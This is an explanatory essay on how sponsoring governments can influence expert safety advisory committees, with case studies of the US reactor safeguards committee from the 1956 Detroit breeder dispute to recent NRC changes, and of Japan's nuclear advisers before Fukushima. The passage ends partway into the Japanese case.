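# Can government AI ethics committees give independent safety advice when their governments promote AI?

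## What an embedded advisory committee is and how its sponsor can influence it

An expert advisory committee is a group of specialists, mostly from outside government, whom officials ask for advice. Governments have used such committees for decades to judge the safety of reactors, medicines and air, and many now have one for artificial intelligence (AI). The same governments often fund AI research, court AI companies and count on AI for economic growth or military strength. The officials who receive a committee's warnings may therefore have strong reasons not to want them, and they usually also choose the committee's members. This conflict of interest is much older than AI, so the history of advisers on reactors, drugs and pollution is directly relevant.

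A committee's *sponsor* is the ministry, agency or commission that sets it up, appoints its members and receives its advice. An *embedded committee* is a group of outside experts that advises from inside the sponsor's organisation and depends on the sponsor for members, staff or money. A sponsor has a *promotional mandate* when a law or its own declared policy commits it to expanding the technology the committee advises on.

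The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the US President, fits all three definitions. Donald Trump created the current council by executive order, citing the need for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (Fortune, *Trump appoints Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, 2026). The White House named the first 13 members in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). They included Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta builds AI models, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that run them. One was a university scientist, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In October 2026, a White House AI task force asked the council for a report on AI's risks (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

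*Adverse advice* is advice to stop, delay or restrict something the sponsor wants to do. An example would be the council telling the White House to hold back certain models until they had better safeguards. A report that described the same dangers but recommended faster deployment would not be adverse advice. A committee *resists* when it gives adverse advice on the merits despite the sponsor's wishes. The sponsor has *absorbed* a committee when the committee shapes its advice to suit those wishes.

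### Why a sponsor might want bad news, and why it might not

A minister who promotes a technology has reason to want honest safety advice, because an accident that outside experts could have foreseen can discredit both the technology and the minister. Honest advice also builds trust. Hesstvedt and Christensen (2021) point out in *Political and administrative control of expert groups* that opposition parties and the public accept a policy more readily when it rests on impartial expertise. That benefit lasts only as long as people believe the experts were free to disagree.

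However, outside experts may define the problem differently from the government, recommend another solution and give the opposition an argument. Heeding a warning also immediately slows a project that the minister has already announced, while the accident it is meant to prevent might never have happened anyway, or might have happened under a successor.

Hesstvedt and Christensen studied how the government influences Norway's temporary advisory commissions, interviewing 15 civil servants and 11 academics and compiling data on 413 commissions that reported from 1990 onwards. None of the civil servants could recall a minister interfering with a commission while it was at work. Ministers shaped commissions beforehand, by setting the question and choosing the members. Civil servants did that too, and also steered the work as it went along. Hesstvedt and Christensen argue that ministers hold back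 because meddling openly would destroy the credibility the commission was meant to supply, and because academics, whose careers do not depend on the ministry, can go public about it. If that is right, a sponsor that wants both reassurance and credibility will act early and out of sight, so the absence of an open quarrel is weak evidence that a committee was free from influence.

### The US Federal Advisory Committee Act

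American law sets some limits on this influence. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups with outside members that advise the President or a federal agency, including committees on reactors, drugs and air pollution. The Act's current text, the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2024), requires membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and says that neither the appointing official nor any special interest may improperly influence the advice. The public may attend meetings and inspect minutes, drafts and reports, but the President or the agency head can close a session by giving written reasons.

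The Act also leaves the sponsor a good deal of control. A federal official must call or approve each meeting and attend it, and may adjourn it. That official also approves the agenda, except for committees that advise the President. Subcommittees that report to a parent committee rather than directly to an agency fall outside the Act, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) explain in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for Congress.

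### The sponsor's levers

A sponsor can influence a committee's advice at seven successive stages: creating the committee, choosing its members, setting the question, supplying staff and data, publishing or withholding the advice, responding to it, and dismissing the members or abolishing the committee.

**Creating the committee.** Whoever creates a committee can usually end it. The exception is a *statutory committee*, whose existence and duties are set by law, so the sponsor alone cannot abolish it. Stuessy and Marchsteiner count 1,021 federal advisory committees in the United States in fiscal year 2023, 58% of them required by statute. A sponsor may also try to take outside advice without forming an official committee. The *Complaint* (2026) by the watchdog groups CREW, Public Citizen and POGO accuses the US Defense Department of doing this. It alleges that Project Meridian, a group on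 future weapons whose members include Elon Musk, has met at least twice behind closed doors without complying with the Federal Advisory Committee Act. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, but they show that whether the Act applies can depend on whether a group counts as a committee.

**Choosing members.** One researcher told Hesstvedt and Christensen that politicians "wanted their own people on the commission". To see how common this was, the study counted academics who had served on several commissions, but only under left governments or only under centre-right ones. On average, 0.57 of a commission's 2.55 academics fitted that description, a little over a fifth. The figure probably overstates deliberate selection, because someone who serves only twice will often serve the same side both times by chance.

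A sponsor can influence a committee through *convening power*, the power to decide whether and when to consult it, and on what question. *Own-initiative power* is a committee's right to give advice that nobody asked for. A Norwegian official recalled a health commission whose instructions made it "pretty explicit that we were supposed to propose cuts". In the American example, the task force asked for advice on three areas of AI risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The government's own use of AI for surveillance has no obvious place on that list. A sponsor may also write the rules by which a committee reaches its answer. In *simultaneous voting*, all members vote without seeing anyone else's vote. In *sequential voting*, they vote one after another, so later voters know how earlier ones voted.

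**Supplying staff and data.** Part-time experts rarely write their own reports. Norwegian commissions had an average of 3.5 secretaries, 1.72 of whom came from the ministry that had appointed the commission. Most of the academics valued these officials for their knowledge of the subject. But one said the secretariat had rewritten a chapter between meetings and removed points the members had agreed on, and a chair said the ministry's staff were furious when told to follow the chair's instructions. The study measured attempts at control but not their effect, so how much they changed the commissions' conclusions is unknown.

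With AI, a sponsor may influence a committee more through data than through drafting. A committee that cannot test a model itself must rely on data from the developer or a government laboratory. The US government's AI testing office, part of the Commerce Department, is not an advisory committee, but advisers might well depend on its results. As of November 2026, its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

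**Publishing or withholding.** The same testing office has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Withholding is not new. The US Atomic Energy Commission withheld a 1956 letter in which its own advisers doubted the safety of a reactor planned near Detroit. Open-meeting laws make this harder, but they don't reveal doubts that members settle in private before the meeting.

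A sponsor can accept advice, reject it or leave it unanswered. A *duty to explain* is a legal duty to give public reasons for departing from a committee's advice. The Federal Advisory Committee Act imposes only a narrow, related duty. Within a year of a public report from a committee that advises the President, the President must tell Congress what action will follow or why none will. The Act puts no such duty on agencies that receive advice from their own committees. Even the President's response to the council's report may come late, because the AI task force that commissioned the report has only 120 days to finish its own work, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

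A sponsor can dismiss a committee's members or abolish the committee. On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and later replaced them (Georgetown CCF, *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee*, 2026). In March 2026 a federal judge found that the new panel breached the Act's requirement of balance and blocked 13 of the appointees. The law therefore had some force, but it did not bring back the old committee. When Raymond (2026) reported on the appeal in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, the panel had not met since the ruling, and appeal judges were questioning whether the block had a legal basis.

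Few sponsors need to go that far. Under the Act, a committee that an agency set up on its own authority expires after two years unless the agency renews it. A sponsor can also decline to reappoint a troublesome member, or drop a committee before it starts work, as Australia's government did with a planned AI advisory body.

### Four tests of a committee's record

With so many levers, most of them invisible from outside, no single fact settles whether a committee is independent. Four questions, put to each case in turn, narrow the matter down:

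1. Did the committee give adverse advice?
2. Did the advice become public?
3. Did it change the decision?
4. What happened to the committee afterwards?

A committee may resist pressure from its sponsor and still fail to change the sponsor's decision, so its advice is independent but protects no one. It may also prevail and then lose its members at the next round of appointments, which can discourage their replacements from resisting.

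A committee's rate of agreement with its sponsor doesn't show whether it is independent. Frequent agreement may mean that the sponsor has brought the committee around to its views, but it may equally mean that the sponsor's proposals are sound, or that officials withdraw bad proposals before the committee sees them because they expect it to object. In that last case, the committee has a great deal of influence, but there is little evidence of it.

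Frequent disagreement is no better a guide. A sponsor can tolerate many objections on small matters, and it can appoint members because they disagree with established policy. The vaccine panel that Kennedy appointed voted to downgrade long-standing recommendations, including hepatitis B vaccination for newborns, though the judge later set the votes aside. Counting only departures from the agency's previous advice would make that panel look unusually bold, but Raymond describes the secretary who picked its members as an anti-vaccine activist.

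Both counts also include only advice that reached the public record. If officials shelve an objection, edit it out of a draft or never ask the committee the question, the record contains nothing to count and looks the same as if the committee had no objections. Historians know mostly about cases in which someone leaked a document, a legislature demanded it or an archive eventually opened.

### What a committee's silence is worth

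A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a government makes 1,000 decisions about a technology and that 200 of them (20%) carry a serious hazard. The committee objects to 80% of the hazardous decisions (160 of 200) and mistakenly objects to 10% of the safe ones (80 of 800).

If every objection becomes public, the public hears no objection in 40 hazardous cases and 720 safe ones. Silence is then reassuring, because it lowers the chance that a decision is hazardous from 20% to 40 out of 760, or about 5%.

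Now suppose the sponsor suppresses half of all objections at random. This removes 80 warnings about hazardous decisions, so the number of hazardous cases met with silence rises from 40 to 120. It also removes 40 mistaken warnings, so the number of safe cases met with silence rises from 720 to 760. The chance that a case is hazardous, given silence, is now 120 out of 880, or about 14%.

| Objections suppressed | Silent and hazardous | Silent and safe | Chance of hazard, given silence |
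| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 720 | 40/760 ≈ 5% |
| Half | 120 | 760 | 120/880 ≈ 14% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 200/1,000 = 20% |

If the sponsor suppresses every objection, the committee's silence carries no information, and the chance of a hazard stays at its initial 20%. In general, if the sponsor suppresses a share *s* of objections, the chance of a hazard given silence is (0.04 + 0.16*s*) / (0.76 + 0.24*s*).

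Published objections remain just as reliable when a sponsor suppresses others. With no suppression, 160 of the 240 public objections concern real hazards, and with half suppressed, 80 of 120 do, which is two thirds in both cases. The sponsor can therefore point to a few well-founded objections even though the committee's silence on other decisions has lost most of its value as evidence of safety. Someone who takes those objections as proof of openness will estimate a 5% risk that an unopposed decision is hazardous, when the actual risk is 14%.

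Random suppression is also a generous assumption, because a sponsor has the most reason to suppress objections that are correct. If it suppressed all 160 of those and published the 80 mistaken ones, silence would cover 200 hazardous cases and 720 safe ones. The chance of hazard given silence would then be about 22%, slightly higher than the 20% estimate without any committee. A sponsor can also weaken the committee without leaving a suppressed letter for anyone to find, by picking members who object half as often as the original committee would have, in hazardous and safe cases alike. Silence would then lower the chance of hazard only from 20% to 14%, the same as under random suppression.

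## The US reactor safety committee inside the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty both to develop nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time outside experts, advised it on reactor hazards. Historians later gained access to the Commission's confidential minutes and letters, so this is one of the few cases where outsiders can see what safety advisers told a promoter in private and what the promoter did about it. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), an official history of early nuclear regulation, reconstructs the most revealing episode, a 1956 dispute over a reactor planned near Detroit. Mazuzan and Walker worked for the Commission's successor agency, but they report that it placed no restrictions on them, and they quote enough of the internal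 record for a reader to disagree with their judgments.

### A promoter that also regulated

Congress created the Commission in 1946, chiefly to produce nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then made it responsible for both promoting and regulating a private nuclear power industry. Five commissioners appointed by the President made decisions by majority vote. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), which covers 1963 to 1971, the agency gave most of its attention and money to weapons and promotion.

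The Commission had set up its first reactor safety committee in 1947, and in 1953 merged it with a second one that dealt with reactor sites. The physicist Edward Teller, who chaired the first, later called it "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop", a remark quoted by Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*. One of its early rules helps explain the unpopularity. The members imagined an accident in which half of a reactor's radioactive fission products escaped in a cloud, and worked out how much controlled land the reactor would need around it:

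radius in miles = 0.01 × √(reactor power in kilowatts of heat)

A reactor producing 10,000 kilowatts of heat needed an exclusion radius of one mile. A plant delivering a million kilowatts of electricity, which produces roughly three times as much heat, needed 17 miles. Power companies wanted their plants close to the cities they served because long transmission lines were expensive. In the early 1950s engineers eased this conflict by enclosing reactors in strong, gastight containment buildings to keep radioactivity inside after an accident.

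In 1956 the committee had no basis in law. The Commission had created it, could dissolve it, and treated its reports as internal papers. It was an embedded committee, and a statute directed the Commission to promote atomic energy.

### The Detroit reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied for a permit to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. A breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes. This one would be cooled with liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

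The Commission's small test breeder, EBR-I, had partly melted during an experiment on 29 November 1955. A rise in temperature slows the chain reaction in most reactors, but it could speed up the reaction in EBR-I. Nobody was yet sure why, though engineers suspected that the fuel rods had bent. The company's engineers were still working out what a bad accident at Lagoona Beach might do. A company physicist calculated that one hypothetical accident, in which the sodium boiled away, would release energy equal to five tons of TNT, but he had no figure yet for two others.

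The committee met on 3 June 1956, heard the company's case and then deliberated in private. Its chairman, Rogers McCullough, set out its unanimous conclusions in a letter of 6 June to the Commission's general manager. The members knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor was unsafe, but they found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could run at that site without danger to the public. They doubted that the company could get this information before the planned start-up. They wanted proof that the design could not develop EBR-I's fault, experiments on whether the containment would survive a meltdown, and more effort on EBR-II, a larger test breeder that the Commission was still designing. The committee was thus also criticizing the Commission, whose own breeder research it thought inadequate.

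The letter was unanimous, but the members' opinions varied widely. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the committee's fast-reactor subcommittee, told Commission staff on 21 June that the letter was a compromise. The members had agreed to write that it was "impossible to say" how likely the experiments were to provide the assurance they wanted. Brooks, one of a more optimistic minority, put his own confidence at about 95% and said that some colleagues' was as low as 50%. The letter gave neither figure, although a commissioner might reasonably build a plant at 95% confidence and refuse to at 50%.

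Brooks then wrote to the committee's secretary to record a worry he thought he had understated. He argued that new technologies always produced "serious surprises", often in details that looked trivial, and that the purpose of a prototype was to find them. He thought the lack of a prototype was the only serious safety argument against licensing the reactor.

### How the letter got out, and the vote

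Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, wanted private companies to build the first generation of power reactors. On 28 June a House appropriations subcommittee pressed him on how little they had achieved. Strauss replied that the Detroit company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend the ceremony. The Commission had not yet decided whether to grant the company a permit, and three weeks earlier its own advisers had declined to vouch for the reactor's safety.

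The next day Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often clashed with Strauss, read the committee's conclusions into the subcommittee's record. The subcommittee had cut a $55 million request to $15 million, and Murray's immediate aim was to get more money by showing how much research remained to be done. He also went to Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw the Commission. According to Anderson's memoirs, Murray believed that the Commission meant to ignore the warning.

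On 11 July the company amended its application and promised many of the experiments the committee had asked for. Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, recommended a permit when the commissioners met on 1 August. His staff agreed with the committee about the safety problems but expected the company to solve them before the reactor ran. Murray asked McCullough whether the committee had changed its view. McCullough said it had not, and Murray voted no. The other three commissioners present voted yes, and the Commission issued the permit on 4 August.

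The conditional permit let the company build the reactor but not operate it until it had resolved the safety questions. Harold Vance, one of the three, admitted that the Commission would not ordinarily grant a permit before it was satisfied on safety. Waiting for that, he said, "might delay a very important program". Murray asked for the press release to mention the split vote, but his colleagues refused.

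### Did the committee resist?

On paper, the committee gave independent advice. Its members were unanimous in their adverse advice, and they retracted none of it when three senior officials pressed them to explain it. In late September, McCullough again told Murray that their position was unchanged.

But the committee had never recommended refusing the permit. Brooks told Price that he did not know whether the Commission should grant it. He thought the advisers had a duty to take the most conservative view of the hazard, and that the commissioners should then decide what probability of an accident to accept, given the project's national importance. Many advisory committees divide the work this way, and there is a good democratic argument for it. In this case it let the commissioners do what Strauss had expected all along while saying they had considered the advice.

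McCullough agreed with them. A week after the vote he wrote to his members that the Commission "has not gone against the advice of the Committee", and called the outcome "temporarily a happy solution". Price had described the usual process to the commissioners in July: "We work them out until they are satisfied and we are satisfied."

The bargaining led the company to take on a serious experimental programme and the Commission to tie its own breeder research to the project. But the committee lost the prototype, which its most cautious members had considered indispensable. A conditional permit also made a later refusal harder, because by then the company would have spent millions of dollars on a finished plant. It is difficult to say how much of the gain came from the advice alone. Murray's disclosure and the company's amended application both came within five weeks of the letter, and Vance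 wanted the word "conditional" in the press release because the public had begun to ask questions. Private advice without the leak might have achieved less. The committee seems to have stood by its findings and let the Commission decide what followed from them.

### The argument that secrecy protects advisers

Anderson formally asked for the letter on 9 July. The commissioners replied that if they disclosed such documents, their advisers would lose independence and the advice would lose its value. They offered him the letter if he would keep it confidential, and he sent it back. They also refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy.

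The argument for confidentiality has some merit. Willard Libby, a commissioner, thought that highly qualified people might decline to serve if their individual positions became public. An insurance executive who supported the committee feared that publishing its reports would also discourage people from serving, because members could be drawn into a political fight. Price thought that a technical letter would mislead people who read it without the surrounding discussions. Advisers may also write less frankly if they expect press coverage.

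The Commission's conduct undermined its case for confidentiality, however. In mid-June, Price had given a copy of the letter to the company whose proposed reactor the advisers had criticised, while Congress and the state where the reactor would stand could not read it. The policy therefore did not protect the advisers from the party with the strongest reason to resent them. When the commissioners learned in October that the company had a copy, they released the letter and conceded that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

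McCullough opposed handing the committee's reports to Congress. When he telephoned the other members that autumn, they agreed to release the ones Congress had asked for, but a majority did not want this to become customary. In a 1957 study of the Commission's licensing, Anderson's staff thought it unreasonable to assume that experts would change the substance of their findings merely because the public would read them. Price had meanwhile suggested publishing summaries that named no members. The Commission tended to treat publishing the committee's advice and revealing who held which opinion as one issue, but his proposal would have allowed the first without the second.

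### Allies who wanted more reactors

The people who forced the letter into the open did not oppose nuclear power. Anderson and his ally Chet Holifield, a congressman from California, wanted the government to build reactors alongside private companies. Days before the permit was granted, the House had narrowly defeated a bill for the government to build six, which Murray alone among the commissioners had backed. The three trade unions that formally challenged the permit also favoured public power, and 1956 was an election year. Walter Reuther, the leader of the car workers' union, said the unions would support the reactor if it proved safe. According to Mazuzan and Walker, no public-interest group was actively opposing nuclear power at the time.

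The committee's warning therefore became public because Congress and the Commission, which both promoted reactors, disagreed about who should do the promoting. If they had wanted reactors built in the same way, nobody with the power to demand the letter would have had much reason to ask for it.

To prevent a repeat, Anderson introduced a bill in 1957 to make the committee a statutory body, and he attached it to the Price-Anderson bill, which the Commission badly wanted. Under Price-Anderson, the government would pay for damage from a reactor accident beyond what private insurers would cover. A study for the Commission had estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause about $7 billion of property damage, and General Electric told Congress that without the Act it would stop work on a reactor it was building. The Commission objected to the provisions on the committee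 but accepted them to get the rest. Both insurers and General Electric supported giving the committee a firm legal status, so the industry evidently saw some value in a credible critic.

Under the 1957 law, the Commission appointed up to 15 committee members for four-year terms. The committee had to review every application for a power reactor, and its report had to be public unless security classification prevented it. The Commission could no longer abolish the committee, bypass it on a new reactor or withhold its report, as a sponsor normally can. It still chose the members and made the final decision. Holifield proposed an amendment to bar the Commission from licensing a reactor after an adverse report, but the House rejected it by a wide margin. In 1962 Congress let the Commission decide whether the committee should review changes to existing permits and licences, because the volume of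 minor changes was overloading the committee.

The committee was still willing to object to individual reactors when its reports were published. In 1959 it reported that it could not consider a novel reactor at Piqua, Ohio, to be "without undue public hazard" unless the builders added more substantial containment, which they did.

### What became of the reactor

The unions lost their Supreme Court case in 1961. The Detroit plant, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, received its operating licence in December 1965 and first supplied commercial electricity in August 1966. On 5 October 1966, while operators were slowly raising its power, two of its 103 fuel assemblies partly melted.

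After months of probing the damaged core, investigators found the cause: two loose pieces of zirconium had blocked the flow of sodium. The builders had installed them to spread out molten fuel if the core ever melted, and had left them off the construction drawings. No sodium leaked, the control rods worked, and Walker judges that the accident did not seriously threaten the public.

This only partly vindicated the committee. Its letter of 6 June had concentrated on the fault in EBR-I and on violent accidents that might break the containment, and neither occurred. Price's staff had predicted that unforeseen problems would probably not endanger anyone outside the plant, and on this occasion they were right. But Brooks had described this kind of event almost exactly, as a surprise in an apparently trivial detail, the kind a prototype is meant to reveal. The Fermi plant in effect served as its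 own prototype, next to a populated area.

### The letter the committee did not send

The 1957 law covered the committee's reports on particular applications but did not oblige the members to publish, or even send, a general warning about reactor design. This gap had become important by the mid-1960s, because companies were ordering much larger reactors.

In November 1965 the committee wrote to Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, about the steel vessels that hold reactor cores. It considered a major rupture very unlikely but thought that one could break through the containment, and it asked for better inspection and new designs. The Commission released the letter with a statement defending its research programme, and industry spokesmen were hostile. The letter still led the regulatory staff to issue stricter criteria for building and inspecting the vessels in 1967. By mid-1968 the committee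 saw substantial progress on the vessels' quality, but not on designs that could survive a rupture.

The Commission complained that it had received no notice. The next time, the committee showed its draft to Price, who passed it to the commissioners.

That draft, from August 1966, dealt with core meltdown. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat even after the reactor shuts down. If a large cooling pipe broke and the emergency cooling also failed, the core could melt through its vessel and then through the concrete floor beneath it. Engineers had relied on containment to hold in the radioactivity in any accident, but they could no longer be sure it would do so in the new, larger reactors. The question arose as the committee was reviewing two of these, Dresden III in Illinois and Indian Point II in New York. Its members disagreed, but they settled on approving both reactors with improved emergency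 cooling and writing to Seaborg to call for better emergency cooling and for research on designs that could withstand a meltdown even without emergency cooling.

The commissioners met the committee on 8 September. They said the public might misunderstand the letter, and Seaborg feared it would harm the industry. He proposed a task force on the subject and asked the committee to hold its letter until the task force reported. Some members protested because they had tied their approval of the two reactors to the letter. After a long discussion, the committee agreed. Its members thought the task force was a good idea, hoped they had already made their point with the draft, and worried that hasty action would support industry critics who called them overcautious. In October they sent Seaborg a milder letter listing the research they considered most important, with core meltdown first.

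The committee thus gave up a critical letter in exchange for a task force. The task force had a chairman and 11 other members, six from industry and five from laboratories and institutes that the Commission funded. The chairman, William Ergen, warned that this membership might make the report too optimistic. The Commission had asked for results in about two months, but the report took a year and appeared in October 1967. It was the first official public acknowledgment that containment might fail after a meltdown, but it recommended only a small effort on the committee's central question, whether a reactor could be designed to survive a meltdown if emergency cooling failed. The Commission picked the least informative of several draft press releases, and the committee expressed its disappointment in February 1968, a year and a half after drafting its own letter.

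The public record from 1966 therefore contains two approvals but not the warning that some members had made a condition of their approval. This episode is the best support for the old argument about secrecy, because the committee held back partly out of concern for how a public letter would look. But secret letters would not necessarily have worked better. The members had written a frank draft knowing that it would probably become public, and they withdrew it only after the sponsor asked. The sponsor had the chance to ask because the committee had given it advance notice as a courtesy.

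### Splitting the promoter from the regulator

Anderson had considered separating the Commission's promotional and regulatory work as early as 1956, but the Commission argued against it. Price and the Commission's general counsel wrote that a separate regulator would struggle to recruit good engineers, who wanted to work near the research, and would lose daily contact with the people who understood the technology best. They also thought a single body should weigh safety against benefits. Anderson's staff found these arguments persuasive for a young industry but expected them to weaken once commercial production began. By 1961 a further study by congressional staff had concluded that promotion often overshadowed regulation inside the Commission.

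In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and a forerunner of the Department of Energy took over weapons and reactor development. The advisory committee moved to the regulator. Japan, by contrast, kept its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

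Two failed bills hint at how the split affected the advisers. Both would have ended the committee's duty to review every application. In 1974, the old Commission proposed that the commissioners decide which applications the committee reviewed. In 1975, its first year, the NRC proposed that the committee decide. The NRC may have been more willing to give the committee this choice because it had no duty to promote nuclear power, but two bills are not much evidence, and other motives may explain the difference.

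### The committee since 2025

The NRC is still a separate agency, but the White House has pushed it towards promoting nuclear power. In February 2025 an executive order made the NRC's actions subject to White House review for consistency with the President's priorities. The administration later fired an NRC commissioner without giving a cause. Executive Order 14300, of 23 May 2025, set tight deadlines for reactor licensing and in some circumstances allowed safety assessments by the Department of Energy, which develops reactors, to replace the NRC's own. An administration staff member then reportedly told the NRC to "rubber stamp" designs the department had already approved. Bowen and colleagues report that the NRC's chairman at the time confirmed the remark to Congress and said he had pushed back.

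The same order required the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to confine its reviews to matters that are "truly novel or noteworthy". Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Government Executive (2025) that this made little sense because the committee had added members to deal with new kinds of reactor.

The committee's statutory status has nonetheless protected it. The administration has ended or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees (Riddle, 2026, *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards*), but this one survives because the order leaves its legal obligations in place. The duty quoted on the NRC's web page, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, is to advise on the hazards of "proposed or existing" reactors and on proposed safety standards. Yet the NRC counts only new reactors and proposed standards as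 the statutory minimum, and leaves other work for the commissioners to refer. It has already extended the operating licences of two plants in Ohio and Illinois without the committee's review. The NRC's own rules called for a review, but it exempted both plants and cited the order as its reason.

**What the reviews cost.** Bowen and colleagues examined 16 approvals of new reactors or their sites since 2000. They measured how long the committee took to report after the regulator's staff had produced an advanced draft of their safety evaluation:

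| Type of approval | Number | Average time for the committee's report | Average share of licensing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early site permit | 6 | 2.4 months | 5.3% |
| Combined licence to build and operate | 8 | 2.5 months | 2.9% |
| Construction permit | 2 | 2.3 months | 11.3% |

The committee cost $5.4 million to run in fiscal year 2023, when it issued 22 reports. Over the four years the study sampled, the average cost per report ranged from $183,000 to $245,000, and most of the budget went to federal staff rather than members.

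These figures probably understate the burden. The elapsed time leaves out subcommittee meetings held before the draft was ready, and one project in Texas had 22 of them. The costs leave out the time that applicants and the regulator's staff spent preparing. Nobody publishes those costs, but according to the study they may exceed the committee's own budget. The study does not come from a neutral source either. Richard Meserve, one of its authors, chaired the NRC, and it drew on interviews with current and former committee members.

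Bowen and colleagues credit the committee with design changes that protect large reactors against the sudden ejection of a control rod, and with prompting the first federal rules on emergency planning. More recently, it raised several safety concerns about a small reactor made by NuScale, and the company addressed them in a later version. The committee reported that the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85% of its 2023 recommendations in full, but that figure doesn't show how many of the recommendations mattered.

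The case for fewer reviews is reasonable. The NRC's staff have regulated reactors for half a century, and companies now hope to build the same design many times. The committee recommended action on only one of the six site permits in the study. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says that reviews often duplicate the staff's work and impose a "high administrative burden on the industry for low safety value". It wants no committee review where the NRC has already approved a standard design. The committee itself has cut its procedures for routine licence extensions, and Bowen and colleagues agree that repeat applications may not need its review.

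Bowen and colleagues disagree with most reformers about who should choose the committee's reviews. They want the committee to have the right to decline a review and the final say on which ones it takes. Proposals from two research bodies, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance and the Idaho National Laboratory, would have it review only what the NRC refers to it, as would a draft bill in Congress. Bowen and colleagues argue that commissioners lack the members' technical range and would rely on staff who might prefer not to have their work examined. At present, commissioners may also fear for their jobs. In 1962, a lawyer for General Electric's nuclear division similarly argued to Congress that the committee could not effectively check the staff if the staff decided what it saw. The opposing argument is that a committee that sets its own workload may overvalue its own reviews, and no official who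 answers to voters could overrule it. By the study's figures, skipping a review might save a modest 3 to 11% of licensing time.

In July 2026 Democrats in Congress objected to a bill that would limit independent reviews of new reactors (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*). In November the NRC went ahead with a rule that focuses the committee on first-of-a-kind designs and emerging safety issues. A rule can change how the committee spends its effort, but only Congress can remove its duty to report on every new power reactor. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the change as "reflective of our mission" in the NRC announcement reprinted as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). He may simply think the committee should spend its time on new designs, as many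 of its defenders do. But McCullough also sounded content in August 1956, and only the Commission's private files showed how uneasy his members had been.

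## Japan's nuclear safety advisers before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at Fukushima Daiichi, the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave the area. Government advisers had discussed both a long blackout and a very large tsunami years earlier. Most of their doubts never reached a formal report, unlike those of the American reactor committee of 1956, which were in a letter that someone could leak. A power company also supplied some of the official reasoning.

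Much of the evidence comes from an inquiry that Japan's parliament set up in late 2011. Its ten members could demand documents, and they and their staff heard from 1,167 people. They published their findings in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012). One member, the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi, had earlier resigned from a government panel in protest, so the inquiry was not neutral about that dispute. The Japanese text, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, is the official version, and the English summary sometimes contradicts it about who did what.

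### A regulator inside the ministry, and a commission to check it

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry promoted nuclear power, and from 2001 it also contained the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency. The United States had separated promotion from regulation in 1974. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a statutory body of five experts outside the ministry, wrote the guidelines for judging reactors and reviewed the agency's safety examinations. It had its own specialist panels.

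Officials moved between the Nuclear Safety Commission, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Kenkichi Hirose headed the commission's secretariat and, at another time, the agency. Kazuo Matsunaga ran the agency in 2004 and 2005 and was the ministry's most senior civil servant when the accident happened. An official with that career ahead of him has little reason to obstruct the ministry's energy policy. After questioning Hirose, the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the accident (NAIIC) concluded that the commission's double check of the agency's work had failed.

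The commission sometimes wanted stronger protections than the agency would accept. In 2006 it began revising its emergency guidelines to match international standards for protecting residents. According to NAIIC's Japanese text, the agency feared that the change would alarm people near the plants and hamper a programme to burn plutonium fuel. The commission failed to persuade the agency, and the revision stalled. The English summary attributes these fears to the commission itself. If the Japanese text is right, the regulator resisted its own safety advisers partly to protect a programme that promoted nuclear power.

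### The blackout that utilities explained away

A station blackout is the loss of all alternating current at a plant, from both the grid and the backup generators. The Japan Times reported in *Long-term power loss not foreseen in nuclear guidelines* (2011) that the commission's 1990 design guideline did not require protection against a long blackout because its drafters assumed power would soon return.

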